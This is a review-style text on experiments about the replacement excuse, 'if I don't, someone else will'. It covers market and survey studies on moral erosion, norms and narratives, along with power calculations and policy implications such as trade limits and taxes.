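
A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. Suppose 100 people decide in each of two conditions and about half of them take the money. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then extends about 14 percentage points in either direction. A study of this size could easily miss an effect of 12.6 points, the increase in the Bonn mouse groups. A researcher would need about 240 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

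Showing that the excuse has almost no effect requires an even larger sample. If the observed difference were exactly zero, ruling out effects larger than five points would take about 770 people in each condition. Saying that participants "do not employ" the excuse is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that a test found no significant difference.

Bartling and Özdemir's result is more convincing because it recurred in the donation game and in both variants of the take game. If three separate comparisons each had a margin of error of 14 points and measured the same effect, their average would have a margin of about eight. But the donation game and the take games differ in who is harmed, so the true effect may not be the same in all three.

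Their argument also depends on a comparison between games. Suppose replaceability increased selfish choices by 15 points in the ultimatum game and by five points in a take game, with a standard error of seven points for each estimate. Only the first increase would be statistically significant. But the difference between them would be ten points, with a standard error of about ten, so it could easily be due to chance. To show that norms limit the excuse, researchers must test this difference, because a significant result in one game and a non-significant result in the other are not enough.

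### How a norm could block the excuse

In the illustrative model, a person takes the money if it exceeds (1 − *r*)*c* + *s*. Replacement reduces the weight of the felt cost *c* but not of the norm cost *s*, so a clear norm may keep the reservation price above the payment even when the person is certain to be replaced. The ratings in the donation game support this explanation, since participants considered taking the money inappropriate whether or not others could take it.

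For example, suppose people's felt costs are spread evenly between €0 and €20, and someone who refuses has a 50% chance of being replaced. The table shows what share would take the money if everyone had the same *s*.

| Payment | *s* | Share taking it when irreplaceable | Share taking it when replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €0 | 50% | 100% |
| €10 | €8 | 10% | 20% |
| €10 | €12 | 0% | 0% |
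| €20 | €12 | 40% | 80% |

Replaceability lowers the average reservation price by €5 in every row. With no norm, this raises the share of people who take €10 from half to all. When *s* is €8, the share rises by only ten points, a difference that a study with 100 people in each condition would fail to detect about half the time. When *s* is €12, nobody takes €10 in either condition, but replaceability doubles the share who take €20.

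On this account, a norm blocks the excuse only up to a certain price, so the excuse should reappear in the donation and take games if the payment is high enough and participants care about the harm as well as the norm. A price list could test this, because it would show any fall in reservation prices, even among people who refuse the original payment.

A norm could also work by changing *r*, the chance of being replaced. People who expect others to obey the norm have less reason to think someone else will take the money. If two possible replacements each take it 10% of the time, the chance of being replaced is 19%, and if each takes it 90% of the time, the chance is 99%. Someone with a *c* of €12 and no *s* has a reservation price of €9.72 in the first case and €0.12 in the second. That person might refuse €9 in the donation game and accept it where no norm exists, solely because of what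 they expect others to do.

If the norm works mainly through *s*, people who see others break it may still refuse as long as they consider the act wrong. If it works mainly through *r*, their restraint should weaken as soon as they learn that others are willing to take the money. Bartling and Özdemir's comparison of games cannot separate these two explanations, but an experimenter could do so by telling participants how often others had taken the money and then measuring the norm again.

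The excuse may also change *s*. Danzer and Holzmann distinguish a personal moral cost, based on how people see themselves, from a social cost, based on how others see them, and suggest that excuses can reduce both. In their preliminary results, participants who read an excuse changed their view of how socially acceptable the selfish choice was. A norm may therefore withstand the excuse only while people consider the act clearly wrong, and repeating the excuse could make them less sure. Even a norm that survives may not prevent harm, since Ziegler and colleagues found that traders in markets caused harm that they still rated inappropriate.

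## Markets in which every trader can be replaced

Bartling and Özdemir saw little sign of the replacement excuse where players agreed that the selfish choice was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found the opposite in a market. When other traders could replace anyone who refused to trade, most people cancelled vaccine donations for a few cents, although they rated such trades inappropriate. The researchers compared three versions of the market, which differed in how many units each person could trade and therefore in whether one person's refusal could prevent harm.

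### Three versions of a market

Each market had five buyers and five sellers, who traded anonymously, one unit at a time. A trade gave the buyer and seller a sum of money, which they divided by agreeing on a price. It also cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF that would have paid for measles vaccine for two people, and the software reminded traders of this after every trade. The two sides took turns making or accepting offers and had 14 seconds for each turn. The market closed when neither side would make or accept another offer.

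The sum shrank as the market went on. In the version called SINGLE, the first trade was worth €3.80 to the pair, and the next four were worth €2.40, €0.60, €0.40 and €0.20. MULTI and FULL had three trades at each of these values.

| | SINGLE | MULTI | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most trades one person can make | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Most trades in the whole market | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Most trades if one person drops out | 4 | 12 | 15 |

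In SINGLE and MULTI, the market cannot reach its maximum without every trader. In FULL, one willing buyer and one willing seller could make all 15 trades between them, so nobody else's refusal would save a donation. The excuse is still partly available in SINGLE, because a buyer who turns down the first trade will probably see another buyer take it. The refusal saves a donation only later, when the market runs out of traders, which a trader has to think ahead to realise.

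The value of a trade depended on how many trades the whole market had already made, and it was the same for everyone. If each buyer had a separate list of values, a buyer who held back would still have the most valuable purchases left to make. This would give that buyer an advantage over the others later, making people harder to replace. Ziegler and colleagues argue that shared values are also realistic for some harmful goods. In a war, for example, guns are worth more to any buyer early on than late.

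The main experiment took place in Amsterdam in 2019, with 100 people in each kind of market. Everyone first filled in price lists alone, and on average they required €1.42 to cancel a €1.50 donation. The traders then had a practice round in which trading harmed nobody, and every group made every possible trade. In the next four rounds, trades cancelled donations, so any drop in trading can be attributed to concern about the vaccines. Another 81 people never entered a market and repeated the price lists four times instead.

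### How much people traded

If nobody had cared about the vaccines, every market would have made all its possible trades. Volume was 75.5% of that maximum in SINGLE, 78.3% in MULTI and 99% in FULL. The difference between SINGLE and MULTI is not statistically significant, so being able to trade several units did not in itself increase the harm, but removing the individual limits did.

The first 40% of trades are fairly easy to defend, because the pair gained more than UNICEF lost and could have replaced the donation and kept the rest. The other 60% did not earn the pair enough to do this. In a FULL market, the last nine trades earned the traders €3.60 in total and cost UNICEF €13.50.

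In FULL, 83% of traders tried at least once to make a trade that left only €0.20 to share. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20, even though they would have kept the whole amount. The two figures are not fully comparable because, as in the Bonn mouse market, traders had many chances to be counted as willing. Each round had three of these trades. The 9% also refers to a single donation, and people asked for less per donation when more donations were at stake (€1.68 for one and €1.27 each for 15). But occasional lapses cannot explain most of the gap, because traders in FULL made an average of 8.2 offers or acceptances for these trades.

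Ziegler and colleagues also compare the 83% with the other markets, where 16% of traders in SINGLE and 32% in MULTI tried to trade on these terms. Part of this difference comes from the rules. When a SINGLE market reaches its last trade, eight of the ten traders have already used their one unit, so only two can still trade. In MULTI, at most six traders can have any units left when the €0.20 trades begin. It is therefore fairer to compare the three markets by volume than by these percentages.

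### Erosion in the single-unit market

The SINGLE market is also relevant to the dispute over whether trading or repetition caused the Bonn result, because people deciding alone made their choices in as many rounds as the traders did. The table shows the share of participants who cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less.

| | Alone | SINGLE |
|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 49.4% | 62.0% |
| At least once in four rounds | 59.3% | 89.0% |

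The gap in the first round is 12.6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −2 to 27. Over four rounds it is 29.7 points, with an interval from 18 to 41. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that single-unit markets partly erode morals, though they had not preregistered this comparison.

As in Bonn, these figures probably understate how willing the traders were, because someone who earned €1.90 from the first trade counts as unwilling even if they would have taken €1. Traders also had more chances to reveal a low price over four rounds, so the rise from 62% to 89% doesn't show that repetition made them more willing.

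Bartling and colleagues found no such gap in Zurich when both settings lasted ten rounds. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The Zurich traders bargained in pairs, while the Amsterdam traders competed in groups of ten. The experiments also differed in who gained when people decided alone. In Zurich, a passive partner also gained from the harm. In Amsterdam, only the person deciding gained, so traders there could accept a deal partly for someone else's sake, but people deciding alone could not.

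In a 2022 version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues defend their simpler comparison by arguing that people have clearer moral views about profiting at a third party's expense than about a choice that also benefits someone else. To check whether shared responsibility could explain the result, they also counted only traders who accepted €0.75 or less, and the gap over four rounds was still 24.7 points. Something about the ten-person market apparently made people more willing to do harm, but the experiment does not identify what.

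### Testing market selection

The high volume in FULL could come from the replacement excuse or from market selection. Individual limits restrict selection in SINGLE and MULTI, but in FULL one unscrupulous pair could cancel every donation without anyone using the excuse.

To see how much selection could matter, Ziegler and colleagues used people's price lists to simulate how much each group would trade if its members had the same scruples in the market as when deciding alone. They then repeated the simulation, giving everyone in a group the scruples of its median member.

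| Share of the selfish outcome | SINGLE | MULTI | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, everyone like the median trader | about 36% | about 29% | about 31% |
| Predicted, actual mix of traders | about 43% | about 43% | about 61% |
| Observed | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |

Differences between traders raise the predicted volume by 29 points in FULL but by only 15 in MULTI and 7 in SINGLE. Selection therefore appears important in the simulation, which predicts that FULL markets would trade about 18 points more than MULTI markets even if nobody used the excuse, compared with an observed difference of 21 points.

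The researchers tested this directly by running FULL markets with two kinds of group. Some groups contained only people whose scruples were in the middle half of the distribution, and the others combined the most and least scrupulous quarters. Participants knew which group they were in. The price lists predict a volume of roughly 39% in the similar groups and 77% in the mixed ones, but the actual volumes were 99.8% and 100%.

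The similar groups had no unusually unscrupulous members to do the trading for everyone else, yet they still made almost every possible trade. This is strong evidence that FULL markets can reach the selfish outcome without selection. It does not show that selection is always unimportant, because volume was already close to its 100% maximum and selection could hardly have raised it. Where the excuse is weaker, a few unscrupulous traders might still do much of the harm.

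The original FULL markets also suggest that selection did not cause the high volume. If it had, only the least scrupulous people should have wanted the €0.20 trades, but 94% of the less scrupulous half and 72% of the more scrupulous half tried to make them. Scruples still had some effect on how eagerly people traded, since the less scrupulous half made nearly twice as many offers and acceptances for these trades (about 10.5 each, against 5.9).

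About a third of participants had asked for more than €1.50 to cancel a €1.50 donation. Somebody who cared only about the vaccines would have taken the larger sum and donated €1.50 of it, so these people may have objected to the act of cancelling. The replacement excuse should have little appeal for them, yet they too traded actively in FULL. Ziegler and colleagues take this as a sign that their morals really had eroded, but some of them may never have thought of donating the money themselves.

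### Changing what traders believe about others

If traders rely on the excuse, they should trade more when they expect others to trade. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues ran new MULTI and FULL markets in which they questioned traders just before the 10th, 12th, 13th and 15th trades. Traders guessed how many of the other nine people would try to make the next trade, and earned €1.50 if they were exactly right. They also estimated, without payment, the chance that the trade depended on their own behaviour.

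Before the tenth trade, people in FULL expected more of the others to be active than people in MULTI did. Within each market, people who expected more activity were more likely to trade, by 6.9 percentage points in FULL and 5.3 in MULTI for each additional person they expected to be active.

The unpaid estimates, however, had a correlation of about zero with the paid guesses in both markets. This is a weakness because the unpaid question measures whether traders think they are pivotal, while the paid question measures only how busy they expect the market to be. The researchers had planned to use the unpaid answers if the two measures agreed, and used the paid ones when they did not. The link between beliefs and trading does not hold when the unpaid answers are used.

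The unpaid question may have been too hard to answer while trading. Among 41 spectators, who saw the same screens but did not trade, answers to the two questions did correlate. The spectators also expected about as much activity as the traders did, so there is no clear sign that traders exaggerated their estimates to excuse themselves.

People may expect others to trade simply because they want to trade themselves, so in 2023 the researchers changed what participants believed about others. They ran FULL markets with 200 new participants and, just before the 13th trade, the first worth €0.20, told them about an earlier session. Half of the groups learned about a session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that trade, and the other half about one in which nobody had. The inactive session came from a MULTI market, so to avoid deception, the instructions said that the information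 might come from a market with individual limits.

| | Told that many had traded | Told that nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| Others expected to try the 13th trade | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of first movers who tried it | 70% | 44% |

The first movers were the people on the side of the market that made offers first, and the researchers had chosen them in advance as the main test. The difference of 26 points has a rough 95% confidence interval from 10 to 42. It shrank later in the session, as people who had expected little trading saw trading continue in their own market.

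In FULL, one willing person on the same side of the market is enough to replace someone, but expecting 3.6 active traders instead of 7.3 could still matter because the sums involved were tiny. Suppose each of the nine others is equally likely to be active. A buyer is then pivotal only if the other four buyers all hold back and at least one seller is willing. The chance of this is about 0.1% for someone who expects 7.3 active traders and about 12% for someone who expects 3.6. With a 12% chance of being pivotal, a person who values the donation at €1.42 would feel an expected cost of 17 cents, which is more than the 10 cents they would earn from an even split.

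The size of the effect is therefore consistent with people judging by consequences, but other motives would also produce it. Someone who learns that nobody made the trade last time may conclude that trading goes against the norm, or that making an offer is pointless. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that people's chance of trading rose by 5.5 percentage points for each additional active trader they expected. This shows that beliefs about others affect trading, but not that they do so only by making people feel replaceable. The link between beliefs and trading was nearly as strong in MULTI, where individual limits make people harder to replace, so conformity may be part of the explanation.

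The traders' own accounts give some further evidence that the excuse played a role. In a questionnaire, people who agreed more strongly that others would have made their trades anyway were more likely to have attempted the €0.20 trades. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale was associated with a 4.5-point higher likelihood. However, people answered after trading, when they had a reason to justify their choices.

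### A norm that people reported but did not follow

At the end of the experiment, participants used Krupka and Weber's method to rate how appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation for €1. After every kind of market, the average rating was "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best. People judged the act a little less harshly when it took place in a market than when someone did it alone. But ratings after MULTI did not differ significantly from those after FULL or SINGLE.

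Trading therefore rose from 78.3% to 99% of the selfish outcome because participants complied with the norm less, without any detectable change in the norm itself. One participant wrote afterwards, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". Ziegler and colleagues argue that the distinction between a weaker norm and weaker compliance matters for policy, because people who disapprove of what they are doing may welcome rules that stop them.

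The raters considered a gain of €1, while the last trades paid about 10 cents each. They might well have judged those trades more harshly, which would make the failure to comply even greater. However, the description did not mention that someone else would have made the trade. Some people may have thought cancelling a donation was wrong in general but acceptable if someone else would have cancelled it anyway, and the ratings would not show this.

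After trading, everyone filled in the price lists again, to measure how far their values had changed outside the market. The average payment that people required per donation fell by 20.5 cents after FULL, 19.8 after MULTI and 9.5 after SINGLE, compared with 6.5 for those who had only repeated the lists. This is some evidence that moral standards were lower after trading, at least for the rest of the session. Holly Doremus had objected that the Bonn experiment gave no such evidence. But the drop after FULL was small compared with the collapse during FULL itself, and replaceability does not seem to have caused it, since the drop after MULTI was about the same.

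People who had traded in MULTI and FULL also underestimated how much the typical participant valued the donation. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these traders took heavy trading as a sign of what others cared about, and did not allow enough for the market's effect on how people behaved. This mistake could sustain the excuse, because a person who thinks others don't care will expect them to trade.

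### Why the norm failed in this market

Danzer and Holzmann point out that these results differ from those of Bartling and Özdemir. In terms of the illustrative model, the norm cost *s* seems to have been high enough in Zurich to stop many people from taking money. In FULL, anyone who traded for 10 cents while certain of being replaced must have had an *s* below 10 cents. Several differences between the two experiments might explain the discrepancy.

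One possible explanation is that a cancelled donation of €1.50 is a minor loss, and people may not bother to follow a norm when so little is at stake. But the harm was larger relative to the gain in Amsterdam than in Zurich. The donation was worth three times the payment in Zurich's donation game and about 15 times a trader's share of the last trades in FULL. The harm per trade was also the same in MULTI, where people held back more. A small harm might still make a norm easier to override once people feel replaceable, but nobody has tested this by running a FULL market with a much larger donation.

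Repetition is a weak explanation for the selfish outcome, because MULTI had as many rounds and possible trades as FULL but did not reach it. Across the three markets, volume was about five to seven points lower in the later rounds than in the first, so traders did not become steadily less scrupulous. It remains possible that repetition weakens a norm only when people are replaceable, since no experiment has varied repetition and replaceability separately.

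The number of rivals also differed. In the Zurich games, at most two other players could step in for the first player, compared with four people on the same side of the market in FULL. If each rival is 10% likely to carry out the act, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two rivals and 34% with four. If each is 50% likely, the chances are 75% and 94%. More rivals therefore strengthen the excuse, but what people expect of each rival matters more. Abellan's planned market would directly test the effect of the number of rivals, which Ziegler and colleagues kept constant.

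The best-supported explanation is that traders in FULL could see others trading. In the Zurich take games, the first player decided before anyone else had acted, and so could still expect the others to respect the norm. In FULL, people watched one trade after another go through, starting with valuable trades that were easier to defend. The 2023 experiment confirms that information about others' trading affects trading.

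This would reconcile the two results if norms block the excuse mainly through *r*, by making people expect restraint from others. But the evidence for this comes only from the Amsterdam markets, and the explanation remains untested in the Zurich games. The questionnaire also provides some evidence against the idea that traders learned from watching. Those who said they had studied the profits at which others were willing to trade were no more likely to attempt the €0.20 trades.

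The market may also have changed what people paid attention to. In a 2015 summary of their work, Bartling and Özdemir wrote that people who recognise a clear norm behave as if they care only about their own conduct, while those who see no clear norm respond to the outcome. Bargaining over prices and watching the total grow might draw attention to the outcome even when a norm exists. Neither research team has tested this.

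The norm itself may have been weaker in Amsterdam, where the average rating was only "somewhat" inappropriate. The Amsterdam results contradict Bartling and Özdemir's firm claim from 2017 but are compatible with the more cautious wording of their 2023 article.

### Making traders pivotal again

Since nearly everyone traded in FULL, Ziegler and colleagues doubt that removing the worst offenders from such a market would achieve much. For example, they don't expect the dissolution of the drug maker Purdue Pharma to end the American opioid crisis if other companies can take its place. They suggest limiting how much each trader may trade, as in MULTI, so that a person who refuses to trade prevents some harm.

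Trade limits make traders pivotal only if they are tight. In MULTI, each of the five buyers could make three trades, just enough for the market's 15. If the limit had been four, any four buyers could have made all 15 trades, and everyone would have been replaceable again. Even with the tight limit, MULTI markets averaged 11.7 of 15 possible trades, so being pivotal restrained people but did not prevent most of the harm.

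The researchers also mention a tax, which reduces the profit from a harmful trade and so doesn't depend on anyone's scruples. In the FULL market, a tax of €1.50 per trade would have made all but the first six trades unprofitable.

Ziegler and colleagues are more wary of quotas on the total, such as systems that cap a country's emissions and let companies trade permits. If demand for permits is high enough, companies will use up the whole quota, and a company that gives up a permit for moral reasons leaves it for another company to use. They warn that this can crowd out moral behaviour. A low enough quota would still reduce the harm directly. A cap of nine trades in the FULL market would have saved more donations than the individual limits in MULTI did, but any trader could have said, correctly, that someone else would use any permit they gave up.

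## Telling people that someone else would do it

In the market experiments, researchers made people replaceable by changing the rules of trade, or changed their beliefs by telling them how much others had traded. Both methods change more than the excuse, because a trader in a busy market also learns what other people consider normal. Danzer and Holzmann kept the situation the same and changed only the justification, by having only some participants read that someone else might make the harmful choice if they didn't.

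### Flights, T-shirts and apples

In January and February 2025, they surveyed 2,414 people who matched the adult German population in age, gender, education and region. Each person made three choices between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions.

| Cheaper option | Greener option | Money saved by the cheaper option | Carbon saved by the greener option |
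|---|---|---|---|
| Flight from Munich to Paris, €85 | Train, €110 | €25 | 156 kg |
| Ordinary cotton T-shirt, €10 | Organic cotton T-shirt, €13 | €3 | 3.2 kg |
| Apples from New Zealand, €3.75 | Apples from Germany, €4.50 | €0.75 | 0.5 kg |

The researchers picked one participant in five at random and carried out one of that person's choices, using money instead of actual tickets, shirts or apples. Someone who had chosen the flight received €25 in cash, while for someone who had chosen the train, who received nothing, the researchers paid the climate charity atmosfair to cut emissions by 156 kg.

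A control group saw only the prices and emissions. An information group also read neutral facts, for example that the plane and the train would both run and still had seats, and that other people faced the same decision. The other two groups read these facts followed by an excuse. The replacement group read that the plane would fly in any case and that, if the participant turned the seat down, "someone else might take it instead". The waste group read that the flight would take place anyway, that it was not fully booked, and that "a seat might remain empty". For shirts and apples, both groups read that the goods were already there. The replacement group then read that someone else might buy them, and the waste group read that they might end up in the bin.

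Neither excuse applied to the real stakes. If the computer drew a participant's flight choice, that person alone determined whether the charity got its money, and no other passenger could take the €25 instead. A participant who judged by consequences and remembered the payment rule should therefore have ignored both statements. Any effect must come from people who answered as if they were really booking a trip, found the excuse comforting even though it was irrelevant, or took the statement as a hint about what the researchers expected.

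### How much the excuses changed

The February 2025 draft covers 2,369 participants. The replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points over the control group and the share choosing the ordinary T-shirt by 5.4 points, but it had no clear effect on apples. The waste excuse raised the shares by 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt and 7.9 for apples.

Danzer and Holzmann called these results preliminary, and the groups were not perfectly balanced. For example, 44% of the control group had the German school-leaving certificate needed for university, compared with 35% of the replacement group. The replacement group also contained more supporters of the AfD, a far-right party that opposes climate policy (26% against 20%), and fewer people who thought that humans cause climate change (60% against 66%). The draft's estimates adjust for these differences.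 But participants answered the political and climate questions after the experiment, so the excuses may have changed some of their answers. If so, adjusting for those answers could hide part of the effect.

A later version of the study is the first chapter of Holzmann's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*. This version covers 2,408 participants and adjusts only for characteristics that the researchers recorded before the experiment.

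| Choice | Share in control group | Effect of information alone | Effect of replacement excuse | Effect of waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 | +6.7 | +12.4 |
| Ordinary T-shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| Apples from New Zealand | 22.5% | −0.8 | +1.9 | +8.2 |

The estimated effects of the replacement excuse are slightly larger here than in the draft. They are not necessarily more accurate, because if the groups differed politically by chance, leaving those differences out of the analysis would exaggerate the effect.

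The comparison with the information group matters more. The replacement excuse raised each of the three shares by about three points more than the neutral facts did, and none of these differences is statistically significant. For flights, the rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2 to 8 points. The waste excuse raised the shares by 7.6 to 9 points more than the facts did, and all three differences are significant.

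The replacement excuse may have added so little partly because the facts already implied most of it. People in the information group had read that others faced the same decision or could buy the same shirt, so they could work out that someone else might step in. However, they had also read that shops throw away unsold shirts and apples, and the waste excuse still had a clear further effect on those choices.

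The waste excuse may have been stronger because it gives people a reason to feel good about the cheaper option. Both excuses imply that the emissions will happen anyway, but refusing the seat benefits someone only if another passenger would take it. In the illustrative model, the waste excuse makes the harm feel less bad and also adds a disadvantage to refusing.

### Beliefs, norms and moral costs

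Danzer and Holzmann expected the two excuses to have opposite effects on beliefs about what other people would do. Someone who hears that others will take the seat should expect more people to fly, and someone who hears that it may stay empty should expect fewer. But the waste excuse raised participants' guesses of how many people would choose the selfish option, by 5.8 points for the flight, 4.4 for the T-shirt and 4.0 for the apples. The replacement excuse clearly raised only the guess for the flight, by 3.6 points.

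Holzmann interprets this as motivated reasoning, in which people who have chosen selfishly persuade themselves that others do the same. A simpler explanation is that participants found the waste excuse convincing and assumed that others in the survey had read it too. In that case, they were right to expect more selfish choices. Both groups overestimated how selfish others were, but the waste group's error was smaller. According to the draft, the waste group guessed that 56% would choose the flight when 42% of the group did, while the control group guessed 50% when 29% did.

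Participants also rated how socially acceptable each option was, from −2 to 2. The replacement excuse raised the rating of the ordinary T-shirt by 0.24 and of the New Zealand apples by 0.25. The waste excuse raised them by 0.23 and 0.18, and lowered the ratings of all three greener options by about 0.15. But the neutral facts alone raised the ratings of the cheaper options by 0.13 to 0.16, and most differences between the excuse groups and the information group were small. Unlike Krupka and Weber's raters, these participants earned nothing for matching the most common answer, and they gave their ratings after choosing, when they had a choice to justify.

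To measure moral costs, the researchers used hypothetical price lists in which the price of the cheaper product fell steadily. People in the control group switched from the train to the flight when the flight was about €44 cheaper, on average. The waste excuse lowered this switching point by about €4.80 and the replacement excuse lowered it by about €3.30. For the other products, only the waste excuse clearly lowered the switching point, by about 40 cents for the T-shirt and 20 cents for the apples.

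Danzer and Holzmann present the falling switching points as a challenge to Ziegler and colleagues' assumption that moral costs stay the same when people become replaceable. The evidence does not settle whether moral costs change, because a switching point measures the whole reservation price, which is (1 − *r*)*c* + *s* in the illustrative model. That price falls when someone feels more replaceable (a higher *r*), even if they mind the harm (*c*) and the breach of a norm (*s*) as much as before.

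### One or two weeks later

About 80% of participants returned for a second survey and faced the same three choices, this time without payment and without rereading the excuses. Among those who received no further information, people from the original waste group were still 17.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose the flight and 9.7 points more likely to choose the New Zealand apples. The replacement excuse no longer had a clear effect on any choice. These figures are less reliable than those from the first survey. For example, the effect of the neutral facts on flights rose from 3.6 points to 12.1, although nobody had reread them.

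Half of the returning participants first learned what share of people had chosen each option. This correction did not weaken the effect of the waste excuse on choices, even though nearly everyone had overestimated how selfish others were. Holzmann reports more success with people's intentions, such as their willingness to heat their homes less, because the gap between the excuse groups and the control group closed. For heating, however, the gap closed mainly because the correction lowered the control group's willingness by 11.7 points, while the replacement group's changed by less than one point. Learning that others were less selfish than they had thought may have made people in the control group feel that enough was already being done.

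### When the replacement is real

The second chapter of Holzmann's thesis reports another survey experiment in Germany, this time with actual replacement instead of a statement about it. Participants could buy up to two products, each of which earned them €2 and cancelled a donation that would have offset 25 kg of carbon dioxide. In one version, the participant was the only customer. In the other, a second customer could buy whatever the participant left.

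Markets with two customers sold 0.68 more products on average than markets with one, but the first customers did not buy more than lone customers did. First customers bought one product more often and two less often. The extra sales came from second customers who bought what the first had not. This resembles the Bonn groups of eight, where most of the additional harm came from having more people who could cause it.

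First customers may have held back out of consideration for the second. Participants rated buying both products as less appropriate when that would leave nothing for someone else. If so, knowing that someone else would do a harmful act is a reason to leave it to them as well as an excuse for doing it, at least when the act is something people enjoy.

Participants also voted on a carbon price that would halve the profit from each purchase. Support was about five points lower among replaceable customers than among the others when the revenue went to the state budget, and about the same in both groups when it went to the participants or to climate projects. This does not fit the suggestion by Ziegler and colleagues that people who disapprove of their own trades might welcome rules that stop those trades.

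### A small doubt as an excuse

People who use the replacement excuse usually say only that someone else might do it, but even a slight doubt about whether a sacrifice will do any good can have a large effect. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to value payments to the American Red Cross that had some chance of failing. When the alternative was a different payment to the charity, a 5% risk of failure reduced the value they placed on the payment by 8%. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same risk reduced it by 32%. Those who used risk in this way were also more likely to avoid finding out whether a choice would hurt someone else. If people treat replaceability similarly, someone who would demand €12 to cause a harm that no one else would cause might accept about €8 if told there was a 5% chance that someone else would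 do it, whereas the model predicts €11.40. This is only an analogy, because Exley did not study replaceability.

### How excuses and responsibilities spread

Outside experiments, people mostly hear excuses from one another. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2020), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Persuasion*, model how this happens. They define a moral narrative as any signal, story or rule of thumb that can change someone's beliefs about how private benefits compare with social costs. Some narratives play down the harm or a person's responsibility for it, and the paper's examples include "if I don't do it, someone else will". Others stress responsibility, such as "What if everyone did the same?" A narrative can persuade people without being true, as long as they find some truth in it.

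The model has selfish people, who never give up money to do good, and moral people, who do so if the good they expect to achieve, plus the esteem they gain, is worth more than the cost. For example, suppose that refusing a harmful deal costs €10, that a moral person values preventing the harm at €20, and that the esteem is worth €2 to them. The esteem offsets €2 of the cost, so they refuse if the expected good is worth more than the remaining €8, which requires more than a 40% chance that refusing prevents the harm. If an excuse lowers their estimate of that chance from 60% to 50%, they still refuse, but if it lowers the estimate to 30%, they take the deal.

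Someone who takes the deal looks selfish to observers who have not heard the excuse. Observers who know the excuse expect even a moral person to take the deal, so taking it reveals little about character. A person who wants to take the deal therefore has a reason to repeat the excuse. Listeners can then use the excuse themselves and pass it on, which is a drawback for anyone who cares about the harm.

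A story that stresses responsibility has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Telling it may persuade a chain of people to behave well, but the teller can no longer plead ignorance and will look bad if they then behave selfishly. In the model, moral people are therefore more inclined than selfish people to spread such stories.

How far excuses and stories about responsibility spread depends on who talks to whom. Bénabou and colleagues distinguish active people, who face the moral choice, from passive people, who do not and so need no excuse. Their main example is how men treat women at work, with men as the active group. In the cases they analyse, active people pass on every excuse they hear, while passive people suppress excuses and pass on stories about responsibility.

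Suppose an active person tells an excuse to one other person, who may pass it on to another, and so on. If each listener has a 50% chance of being active, the excuse reaches one more active person on average before someone suppresses it. If active people talk mostly to each other and the chance is 90%, it reaches nine. In the model, mixing active people with others therefore makes people behave better on average, and separating them makes the two groups' beliefs diverge.

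The stories people hear also depend on what people do by default. Where good behaviour is the default, nobody needs to argue for it, so people hear only excuses. They hear both excuses and arguments for good behaviour where selfishness is the default. Judging places by the arguments heard there could therefore make the better-behaved one seem worse.

### Stories that deter harm

Hillenbrand and Verrina (2022), in *The asymmetric effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*, tested stories for and against sharing in the dictator game, with 282 people in a Bonn laboratory and 689 online. Each person had ten points to divide. Before deciding, some read two comments that earlier participants had written in favour of an equal split, and others read two in favour of keeping everything. Independent raters had picked the most convincing comments of each kind. Everyone also saw a chart of how people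 had divided the money in similar experiments, so that the comments would not change beliefs about what others do.

| Average points given | No comments | Comments for sharing | Comments for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2.76 | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Online | 3.28 | 3.99 | 3.20 |

The comments in favor of sharing raised giving by 17% in the laboratory, where the difference is only marginally significant, and by 22% online, where the evidence is strong. The comments in favor of keeping the money barely changed average giving. In the laboratory, people whom an earlier test had classed as selfish gave more after reading these comments (1.83 points instead of 0.62), but this did not happen online.

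In a follow-up experiment, the selfish arguments made keeping everything seem more appropriate and sharing equally seem less so. Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that people still did not act on the arguments because following someone else's argument makes a person look easily influenced, which most people dislike. A story can change how people rate a selfish act without making the act more common, so the changes in ratings that Danzer and Holzmann found are weak evidence that norms caused the changes in choices.

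The two studies reached different conclusions about whether excuses work, and their designs may partly explain why. Hillenbrand and Verrina used the chart to fix people's beliefs about others, while the German survey left those beliefs free to change. Hillenbrand and Verrina also attributed the excuses to other participants, whose motives a reader might suspect, whereas Danzer and Holzmann presented theirs as part of the situation. Finally, the participants' comments justified keeping money from a stranger, which is harder to excuse than buying a shirt that somebody has already made.

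The researchers supplied the stories in both of those studies, but Foerster and van der Weele (2018), in *Persuasion, justification and the communication of social impact*, let participants decide what to tell each other. They paired 228 people in Amsterdam as senders and receivers for several rounds. Each person could take €10 or give it up for a chance to help GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people in East Africa. Giving it up earned the charity €15 and the participant €5 in half of the rounds on average, and earned nothing for anyone in the rest.

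Only the sender received a clue about the kind of round, and the clue was right two times out of three. After a good clue, giving up the €10 cost a person €6.67 on average and brought the charity €10. After a bad clue, it cost €8.33 and brought the charity €5. The sender then showed the receiver a green card for high impact or a red card for low impact, and could misreport the clue.

About half of the participants always reported honestly. When choices were private, more than 40% exaggerated the impact at least some of the time, although they earned nothing from the other person's donation. In other sessions, senders had to reveal their own choice to the receiver and later announce it to the whole room, along with the card they had shown. These senders were significantly less likely to report high impact, because a sender who showed a green card and then kept the money would look like a hypocrite.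 Receivers were about 40 percentage points less likely to donate after a red card.

Making behaviour visible often makes people more generous, but in this study it also made them downplay the value of generosity. The published version, *Casting Doubt* (2021), confirms that people report positive impact less often when they care more about their image. The theory of moral narratives predicts this for people who want an excuse.

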